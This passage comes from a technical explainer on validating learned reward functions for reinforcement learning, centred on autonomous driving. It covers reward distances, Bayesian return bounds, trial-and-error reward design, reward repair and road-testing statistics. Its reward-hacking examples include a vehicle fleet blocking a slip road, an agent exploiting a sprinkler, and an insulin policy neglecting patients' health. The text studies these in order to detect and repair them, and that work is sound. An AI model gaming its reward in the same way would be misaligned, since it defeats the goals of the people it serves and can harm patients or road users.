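The main theorem considers two policies, π₁ and π₂, where R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. If an engineer relies on R₂ and switches from π₁ to π₂, the loss under R₁ satisfies

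J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

J₁ is the expected return under R₁, d is the STARC distance, and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of STARC. Unlike in the EPIC result, the loss here is relative to the full range of returns. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form, so a large STARC distance means that some switch of this kind would cause a large loss. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance with both limits differs from STARC only by bounded factors.

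These theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments of this kind, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, 0.86 for a version of STARC that measured size and distance in the same way, and 0.87 for a slightly different version.

The estimates were less accurate in Reacher, which has continuous positions and speeds. The version of STARC used there, which ranges from 0 to 2, gave two equivalent rewards an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, apparently because random errors could only increase the estimate. A reward with a second, less important target got 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and an opposite reward 1.71. The order was right, but an engineer who had only the 0.90 estimate might have rejected a good reward. The distance also applies to only one environment, so the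 engineer would have to recalculate it with the transitions of icy roads.

### What a distance means when nobody knows the true reward

All these experiments measured the distance to a benchmark reward. For driving, an engineer can measure the distance only to another imperfect reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a reference reward to a large amount of human data, then comparing it with rewards that are cheaper to produce. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the reference is within 0.10 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.05 of the reference, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true one. For driving, however, nobody can measure how far the reference is from the true reward.

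Disagreement is more informative. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward, although the engineer can't tell which. The engineer could then find the transitions where the adjusted rewards differ most and ask people about those situations. For example, if an updated reward differs from a trusted older one mainly at pedestrian crossings, people can judge recordings of crossings.

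Agreement between rewards proves much less than disagreement. Gleave and colleagues propose grouping rewards learned with different methods or data, and suggest that a large group is more likely to be right. This is reasonable if the rewards make independent mistakes, but rewards fitted to the same recordings often share mistakes. If several rewards for the feeding robot all lacked information about the food, probably none of them would penalize spilling it. Driving rewards fitted to data without crashes may all set the crash penalty too low, and a trusted older reward may have the same fault.

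It is also unclear how small a distance has to be for a learned reward to train good policies. Baur and colleagues measured EPIC distances from the benchmark in three grid worlds, for rewards learned from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. The distances were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.52, not far below the 0.71 of uncorrelated rewards, yet the policies trained on these rewards scored 100, 100 and 95 out of 100. In the second world, another combination of feedback had a slightly smaller distance of 0.380, but its policies scored only 82. In Point Maze, by contrast, rewards at distances of 0.4 to 0.6 trained very poor policies. A limit that works for one task may therefore not work for driving.

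### Comparing a reward with others that fit the same data

Many reward functions fit the same human answers, and fitting methods usually return only one of them. An engineer can instead collect a range of rewards that fit well and check whether a particular drive or policy scores similarly under all of them. If it doesn't, the data are not enough to determine how good it is.

The simplest way to get other rewards for comparison is to train an ensemble, a set of networks fitted separately to the same data from different random starting points. Suppose five networks give a drive through a flooded street returns of 8, 7, −40, 9 and −3. The spread matters more than the average of −3.8, because it shows that the engineer needs more data about floods. As with any group of similar rewards, all five networks may make the same mistake.

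The raw outputs of an ensemble can also mislead. In the shuttle example, rewards A and B give 10 and −8 for the same trip but lead to the same behaviour, so the difference between their outputs is meaningless. When rewards have different scales, the one with the largest numbers dominates the average. Baur and colleagues found evidence of such problems when they fitted a separate reward to each kind of feedback and averaged the outputs. In the lunar landing task, policies trained on the average scored 59.9, compared with 93.5 for policies trained on a single reward fitted to all the feedback together.

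Bayesian methods give each possible reward function a probability. They start from a prior, P(R), which describes how plausible each reward is before anyone looks at the data, and update it according to how well the reward explains the answers:

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R)

The result is called the posterior. For comparisons, P(data | R) is usually the Bradley–Terry probability of all the answers people gave. A reward that fits poorly gets a low probability, while rewards that fit equally well keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior.

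### A lower bound on a policy's performance

Bayesian reward learning used to be very slow. An older method that learns from demonstrations has to work out the optimal behaviour for each reward it considers, which can take more than ten hours for one reward in an Atari game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this step by learning from comparisons between demonstrations. With 66 comparisons, its method produced 100,000 sample rewards in about five minutes on a laptop.

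They first train a neural network to turn each game image into a short list of features. The network learns from the comparisons and from side tasks, such as predicting the next image or how much time separates two images. They then freeze the features φ(s) and model the reward as a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s). A sampling program changes the weights a little at a time and accepts or rejects each change at random, favouring weights that fit the comparisons better. Over many steps, each set of weights appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

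To evaluate a policy π, the engineer runs it and records Φ(π), the average total of each feature over an episode. The expected return under any sample reward is w · Φ(π), so a single set of runs is enough for all 100,000 samples. The engineer then sorts the returns and takes the value 5% of the way up from the lowest as a lower bound. If the assumptions behind the posterior are right, there is a 95% probability that the policy's true expected return is at least that high.

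An invented example shows how the bound can change a decision. A policy completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest. All the sample rewards give 10 for success and 0 for staying parked, but they differ about the crash:

| Share of sample rewards | Crash return | Expected return of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −50 | 4 |
| 20% | −80 | 1 |
| 10% | −200 | −11 |

The mean expected return is 1.9, which is higher than the return from staying parked. The 95% lower bound is −11, so an engineer who used the bound would keep the car parked until there was enough data to estimate how bad a crash is.

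### What the bound caught in games

Brown and colleagues tested the bound on Beam Rider, a shooting game. They evaluated four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training, and a policy that did nothing. The do-nothing policy stayed alive until the game timed out after almost 100,000 steps:

| Policy | Mean predicted return | 95% lower bound | Actual game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
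| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

Doing nothing was the best policy by the mean. The researchers had suspected that the learned reward might give a small positive amount at every step, which would add up over a very long episode. Some of the sample rewards gave a negative amount instead, so the lower bound for doing nothing was very low. EPIC ignores this constant, but here the disagreement between samples revealed it.

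The bound was less helpful in the brick game Breakout. A policy that never released the ball scored 0 but had a lower bound of 1.0. A policy trained on the most probable reward had a bound of −370.2, although it scored 401. An engineer who relied on the bound would have chosen the policy that scored 0. Brown and colleagues think the better policy looked risky because it reached upper layers of bricks that none of the demonstrations, the best of which scored 32, had reached.

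They then added one recording of each policy to the ranking, with the good policy's at the top and the do-nothing policy's at the bottom. The bounds changed to 289.1 for the good policy and −13.5 for the do-nothing policy, which is the right order. But the researchers had to know which policy was better to make this fix. In driving, people would likewise have to judge a recording of a new policy before the engineer could rely on the bound for similar behaviour.

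In Enduro, a racing game, the researchers evaluated human play instead of trained policies. A good drive had the highest bound, at −113.2, and a drive that deliberately rammed other cars had the lowest, at −214.3. The order was right, but the method sets the scale of the weights arbitrarily, so the bound can help compare policies but can't show whether a policy is safe in absolute terms.

### What the bound assumes

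The bound covers only rewards that the frozen features can express. If the features do not distinguish a cyclist from a parked motorcycle, none of the 100,000 samples can penalise passing close to the cyclist without also penalising passing close to the motorcycle, and the samples will agree because they share this limitation. Separately trained networks in an ensemble can learn different features, but there is no guarantee that any of them will learn the one needed.

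The method also assumes that the engineer knows how people make mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the number β represents how reliable the answers are assumed to be. If β is too high, the posterior will be too narrow. Baur and colleagues tested wrong assumptions of this sort in simulated feedback. In one case, policies trained with a reward fitted to a single kind of feedback kept only 10% of their usual performance.

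Where the data leave a question open, the posterior depends on the prior. Suppose a reward has just two weights, one for completing a trip and one for crashing. Every direction of the weights is equally likely under the prior, and the comparisons establish only that completing a trip is good and crashing is bad. There is then a 50% posterior probability that a crash is no worse than a completed trip is good, and a 95% probability that it is less than 13 times as bad. For driving 10 km trips to score higher than staying parked only when the car crashes less than once per 500,000 km, a crash would have to be about 50,000 times as bad. More than 99% of the sample rewards would give a car that crashes on one trip in 100 a higher score than one that stays parked, so the 95% lower bound would also be higher for the car that crashes.

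A prior that reflects how bad crashes are would help, but someone has to choose it, as with a hand-written penalty. The engineer also has to choose the bound's level. A 95% bound leaves out the worst 5% of the sample rewards, which may be the ones that give a rare injury the right weight.

Finally, the feature totals must be accurate. If a policy crashes on one trip in 50,000 and the engineer measures it over 10,000 trips, there is an 82% chance of recording no crashes. The calculation would then treat the policy as one that never crashes, and drawing more samples from the posterior would not correct that.

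### Faster posteriors from several kinds of feedback

MAVRL, the 2026 method of Baur and colleagues for combining four kinds of feedback, is also Bayesian. It replaces the slow sampling with a network that predicts the mean and variance of the reward for a given state and action. On the grid worlds, fitting took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a sampling method, and the resulting policies were as good or better. MAVRL also worked on the simulated control tasks, where the sampling method was not practical.

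The variance shows engineers where the reward is uncertain. In driving, for example, the variance might be low on motorways and high at level crossings. Baur and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to decide what feedback to collect next, but have not tried this.

Knowing how uncertain the reward is at each step is not enough to bound the return of a whole drive, because the bound also depends on whether the steps share errors. MAVRL draws the random part of the reward separately for each step. If the reward at each of 600 steps has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors mostly cancel, and the return has a standard deviation of about 2.4. If every step has the same error instead, the standard deviation of the return is 60. Brown and colleagues' method can represent a shared error because each sample is a complete reward function, which is how it exposed the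 do-nothing policy in Beam Rider. The main experiments with MAVRL report the reward's uncertainty at each step and the policies' performance, but no lower bound on a policy's return.

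## What does a policy trained on the reward reveal?

Most of the checks so far examine the reward function itself or the scores it gives to chosen drives. An engineer can also train a policy on the reward and watch how it behaves. Gleave and colleagues named this the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of a policy. Without a benchmark reward for driving, people have to judge the car's behaviour or count outcomes such as collisions.

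### The case for watching behaviour

Watching a policy trained on the reward tests its behavior, which is what people ultimately care about. A reward function can do harm only when a policy acts on it, and some strange rewards are harmless. The grid-world reward that gave about 1 whenever no goal was visible, for example, still trained good policies.

Training a policy on the reward can also expose a flaw that nobody thought to test for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a simulated fleet of autonomous vehicles that has to merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The reward is the average speed of all the vehicles, but the real goal is a short journey for everyone. The fleet trained on this reward blocked the slip road, so traffic already on the motorway kept moving at full speed while the vehicles behind the fleet could not join it. An engineer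 choosing test drives would probably think of crashes and red lights before a blocked slip road.

Some faults appear only when a policy's own actions determine what it sees next. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car that strays slightly from the centre of its lane, an error that can grow until the car leaves the road. A test that compares each planned path with a recording treats every small error separately, so it can miss that the car would end up off the road.

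DeepMind (2020) uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that exploits a loophole in the task, and attributes it to the way people specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues likewise consider the term "reward hacking" unfair to an agent that correctly optimises a flawed reward function. On this view, a policy that blocks a slip road is good evidence of a bad reward, although failed training can also make a policy behave badly.

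### How training can hide a bad reward

Wulfe and colleagues object that the rollout method cannot separate faults in the reward from faults in the training algorithm. If a car clips the kerb at every right turn, the reward may favour cutting corners, or the algorithm may not have learned to steer.

Training can also miss a real flaw in the reward, which is the more dangerous mistake. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a grid world in which an agent should water tomatoes. A sprinkler square makes all the tomatoes look watered when they are not, and the reward depends on how they look. When training began from a policy that already watered some tomatoes, the researchers did not see the agent exploit the sprinkler. The flaw appeared only when they started from a random policy. Developers of self-driving cars who start from a network that already imitates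 human drivers might miss a similar flaw.

Good behaviour at the end of one training run is weak evidence of how a policy would behave after a longer run. In a task that involved giving insulin to simulated patients, policies trained on a repaired reward did nearly as well as possible at first, but got worse when they were trained for much longer.

### The loophole check

Knox and colleagues suggest a way to test whether the reward caused a policy's bad behaviour. An engineer takes a trajectory in which the policy behaved badly and makes a second version, changing only what is needed to remove the bad behaviour. The engineer then calculates the return of both. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole.

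Suppose a car goes round a roundabout five extra times before leaving it. Its reward gives 1 for every metre the car moves towards its destination and nothing when it moves away. Each lap takes the car 30 metres closer and then 30 metres further away. These figures are invented:

| Drive | Metres towards destination | Metres away | Return | Return if moving away subtracts 1 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
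| Leaves at the right exit | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Makes five extra laps first | 1,150 | 150 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

The original reward gives 150 for the extra laps, so it has a loophole. Subtracting 1 for each metre in the wrong direction removes the incentive, but the two drives then get the same reward. To discourage the laps, the designer would also need to add a term for the passengers' time.

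If the corrected drive had scored higher, the reward would have ranked this pair correctly, and the engineer would then look for a fault in the training. Tien and colleagues used similar reasoning when they found that their poor policies had higher returns under the learned reward than good ones did. With a neural reward, the engineer would usually have to rebuild the corrected drive in a simulator.

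Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed. They suspect that designers had already seen such loopholes during development and changed the reward until they went away. They did find a mild loophole in a racing game, where the reward encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the track and so kept it off the fastest line. Mild loopholes are harder to spot because the policy still looks competent, and the check can begin only after someone notices that something is wrong.

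### Tuning a reward until the policy looks good

Eight of the research teams in the driving survey told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a policy on it, looked at the result and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design and treat it as a warning sign.

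A designer who picks the reward that performs best with one algorithm, one set of training options and one training time risks overfitting to those conditions. The reward may work badly under others. Designers probably train the final policy for longer than the policies they used for tuning, so the finished system may differ from anything they tested.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how serious this problem can be. They used the Hungry-Thirsty grid world, where an agent must drink before it can eat. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried nine values for each number and removed combinations that obviously rewarded the agent for staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one in every setting and ranked the reward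 functions by the number of steps the agents spent without hunger during training.

If a good reward were good everywhere, changing the training options would leave this ranking mostly intact, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) would be close to 1:

| Change in training | Reward functions compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
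| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm from PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

PPO, A2C and DDQN are widely used learning algorithms. For the other pairs of algorithms tested, the correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.13. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it averaged about 47 steps without hunger per 200-step episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99.

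These scores include the early part of training, so a low score may reflect slow learning rather than a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour. A different discount factor can also change which policy is optimal. The results therefore show that a trained policy's performance depends heavily on choices unrelated to what people want, not that thousands of rewards were wrong. Wulfe and colleagues identified this dependence as a weakness of the rollout method.

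The researchers then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning design a reward for the same task. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the best results. Twenty-two tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. For 15 of the 22, an abandoned reward did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode under DDQN and submitted one that averaged 0.2. This strict test counts a final reward as overfit if it does clearly worse with even one algorithm, including one the participant never meant to use.

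Nearly all participants added rewards for intermediate steps such as drinking, although every available algorithm could learn from a simple reward for not being hungry. Most (83%) set the reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One person gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever.

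Booth and colleagues studied only one small world, and they could detect overfitting because the true goal was a simple count, which developers of a driving reward would not have. Those developers can still retrain on a finished reward with another algorithm, a new random start and a longer training time, and check whether the policy behaves the same way. Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching a policy. The designer may be tuning a shaping term that is separate from the true reward, or may have learned something new from the behaviour about what people want from the task.

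### Repairing a reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* replaces hand tuning with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). A designer writes an initial reward, and a neural network learns a correction g:

repaired reward = original reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, such as an older controller. People compare trajectories from the two policies and say which are better. The method then refits g to all the answers collected so far.

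When the original reward misranks two trajectories, g could correct the order by raising the better one's score or lowering the worse one's. PBRR favours lowering, because hand-written rewards often score some behaviour too highly. It adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss. One keeps g near zero on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and the other keeps g near zero on the better trajectory of each misranked pair. Both penalties weaken over time, so that g can also correct a reward that is too low.

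The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with rewards that were known to fail:

| Task | Original reward | Behaviour of the trained policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a motorway | Average speed | Blocked the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | Stayed at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Giving insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes | Low cost of treatment | Sacrificed health to save money | 1,521 |
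| Setting pandemic restrictions | Health and the economy, but not the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low | 6,241 |

After two rounds of comparisons, PBRR's policies had higher benchmark returns than every competing method's on three tasks. On the motorway task, PBRR tied with a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. The researchers later extended the main experiments to nine random seeds, and no competing method did significantly better than PBRR at any point after the first round.

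One competing method also learned a correction, but it compared only trajectories from its own latest policy. In the tomato task, that policy passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. The comparisons showed that passing more of these tomatoes was better, so the method raised the reward for that part of the grid. The agent kept returning there and never explored the tomatoes in the other half. PBRR avoided this problem because the reference policy supplied trajectories from other parts of the grid. A random reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, which suggests the reference matters mainly for the variety it adds.

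Several competing methods also swung between good and bad policies as they received more comparisons. In a simulation, researchers can pick a good round by looking at the benchmark return, but a car maker could not. For driving, steady improvement therefore matters as well as the best score.

The evidence has a large gap because a program, rather than people, generated all the answers from the benchmark reward. The researchers say that collecting so many answers from human experts would have cost too much. At one minute per comparison, a round would take about 6 hours for the motorway task and 104 hours for the pandemic task. PBRR also needs fairly reliable answers and a reasonable initial reward. In the tomato task, it did worse when the simulated people made many more mistakes, and it failed to reach near-optimal performance when the initial reward was a random network.

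The paper proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes and compare every trajectory that either policy could produce. For the motorway, the method compared 19 trajectories from each policy per round. If a car crashed on one trip in 50,000, a sample of 19 would almost certainly contain no crash, and without one the comparisons could not correct a crash penalty that was too low.

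### Searching for situations the policy has not met

Watching a policy doesn't show how the reward function scores places the policy never goes. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) illustrates this with a robot whose designer did not think of lava. The robot's reward depends on a program that classifies terrain. Lava is unlike anything in the program's training data, so its classification is meaningless and the reward is arbitrary. The robot might drive into the lava even if it had behaved perfectly on every type of terrain its designer had tried.

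Testing a reward in a harder environment can reveal flaws that an easier one misses. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, researchers calculated the best policy for each of the experts' 30 final rewards. The policy behaved correctly for 25 of them when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. This was harmless when the food was close, but when it was far away, staying at the water earned more reward than going to get food.

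People can't try every road layout, so Abouelazm and colleagues want to base an automatic check on programs that search for likely accidents. Such a program might delay when a pedestrian steps into the road, rerun the policy, keep the change if the car came closer to a collision, and repeat.

Abouelazm and colleagues have not built or tested such a check. If it found a crash, that alone would not show a fault in the reward, because some crashes in extreme scenes are unavoidable. For the others, an engineer would still need the loophole check to tell whether the reward scored the crash higher than a safer response. The search would also be fitted to one policy, and a new policy trained on the same reward might handle those scenes well and fail in others.

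A search can also target the reward directly. Booth and colleagues describe a 2021 method by He and Dragan that looks for environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour. The method shows these environments to the designer, who can then revise the reward but must first recognise the behaviour as wrong.

### Why old data cannot validate the reward

All of these tests require running the policy. Wulfe and colleagues point out that running experimental policies is often out of the question in driving and healthcare, where a bad one could injure people. Off-policy evaluation seems to avoid this problem by estimating how well a new policy would do from data that another policy or human experts have already produced.

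A common form, called importance sampling, takes a weighted average of the recorded returns:

estimated value = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ G(τᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the original decision-maker would. If the new policy is twice as likely as the original decision-maker to choose those actions, the record counts double. Other forms of off-policy evaluation fit a model to the data and use it to predict returns, or combine such a model with the weights.

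The return G in this formula is computed from the reward function. If the reward is wrong, off-policy evaluation estimates the wrong quantity, and more data only makes that estimate more precise.

The insulin task shows what this could mean for patients. The researchers ran it in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, so their policies could fail without hurting anyone. The original reward favoured low spending on insulin and hospital visits, and the policy trained on it neglected patients' health. Suppose that a hospital had no simulator and tried to evaluate a similar policy from its records. These figures are invented, and assume that doctors had given each dose to a random half of 1,000 patients:

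| Recorded treatment | Patients | Average return (minus the cost) | Average health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 500 | −20 | 40 |
| Standard dose | 500 | −50 | 80 |

A new policy would give the low dose to 90% of patients. Each low-dose record therefore has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each standard-dose record has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimated return is 0.5 × 1.8 × (−20) + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−50) = −23, compared with −35 for the doctors. The estimate is correct and the new policy would save money, but the average health score, calculated with the same weights, falls from 60 to 44.

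Off-policy evaluation can reveal the harm here only because the hospital recorded health separately and somebody thought to look at it. The harm shows up in the health score, which evaluators can estimate from the old data for a policy nobody has tried.

A cost-based reward can have the even worse flaw of favouring early death. In the simulator, every reward after a patient's death is zero. If a reward consisted only of costs and did not penalise death itself, an early death could score higher than years of successful treatment, just as an early crash scored higher when each step of a drive had a reward of −0.25. Off-policy evaluation would count the money saved as an improvement.

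The estimates can also be poor even when the reward is right. Suppose human drivers choose a manoeuvre 10% of the time and the new policy always chooses it. A drive with one such manoeuvre has a weight of 10, and a drive with five has a weight of 100,000, so a few recordings can determine the estimate. Wulfe and colleagues note that importance sampling also requires the probability that the original decision-maker would take each action, which nobody knows exactly for human drivers. If the recordings contain no crashes, no weighting can estimate the value of a crash.

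### How far a car has to drive

Eventually a car has to prove itself on the road, and the distance required is long. Suppose that crashes occur independently and at a constant rate of one per D kilometres. The probability of driving d kilometres without a crash is then

P(no crash) = exp(−d / D)

To rule out a rate of more than one crash per 500,000 km with 95% confidence, this probability must be no higher than 5% when D is 500,000. That gives

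d = 500,000 × ln 20 ≈ 1.5 million km

Twenty cars that each covered 300 km a day would need about 250 days to drive 1.5 million km. One crash along the way would raise the required distance to about 2.4 million km. Even a car twice as safe as the standard, with one crash per million km, would have only a 22% chance of driving 1.5 million km without a crash. For an event 100 times rarer, such as a particular kind of serious injury, the cars would have to drive 150 million km without one.

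Assuming a constant rate is optimistic. Knox and colleagues report that critics fault official disengagement figures for ignoring how difficult the driving was, which software version was in use and how serious the avoided outcomes would have been. These criticisms apply here too. A million kilometres on quiet motorways is weak evidence about city streets, and a major software update may make the earlier distance irrelevant.

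A policy's good driving record is only indirect evidence about its reward. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy that drove far more safely than its reward required. If a company used such a reward to train its next model, the first model's safety record would not guarantee that the second would drive as well. McKinney and colleagues found that a reward could work for one policy but fail to train another.

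### Independent measures, simulators and gradual release

Road tests are more informative if they measure outcomes that the reward leaves out. On the motorway, the policy that blocked the slip road scored very well on average speed. Measuring average journey time would have revealed the problem, because the vehicles stuck behind the fleet were not moving. For a taxi service, such outcomes might include injuries, complaints from cyclists and whether passengers book again. Knox and colleagues suggest repeat bookings as a possible alternative to satisfaction surveys.

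A measure stays independent only as long as nobody tunes the system to improve it. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Developers who check journey times after every change to the reward will gradually fit the reward to those times, so they need to set aside some outcomes and some test routes until the end.

Simulators can test a policy in thousands of dangerous situations that would be rare or unacceptable on the road, and can rerun one scene with a small change, which the loophole check requires. But Yang and colleagues list several weaknesses in how developers currently evaluate refined driving policies. Leading systems have similar scores near the top of some benchmarks, interactive simulators use coarse scores, and few researchers test on real vehicles. Simulators also can't show whether a ride would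 frighten passengers unless someone has already modelled what frightens them.

Gradual release limits the harm while the evidence builds up. A company can start on a closed track, move to quiet roads with a safety driver, and then add busier roads, bad weather and more cars. The formula above shows what each stage can rule out if there are no crashes:

| Crash-free distance | Crash rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
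|---|---|
| 1,500 km | More than one per 500 km |
| 15,000 km | More than one per 5,000 km |
| 150,000 km | More than one per 50,000 km |
| 1.5 million km | More than one per 500,000 km |

The company would therefore probably detect a very bad policy early, when few cars were on the road and someone was ready to take over. A policy that crashed once every 50,000 km would usually pass the first two stages, with about a 74% chance of covering 15,000 km without a crash. The company would probably find out only after it had put more cars on the road. Each stage should also add new conditions a few at a time, because 150,000 km in dry weather is almost no evidence of how safely the policy will drive on the first day of snow.
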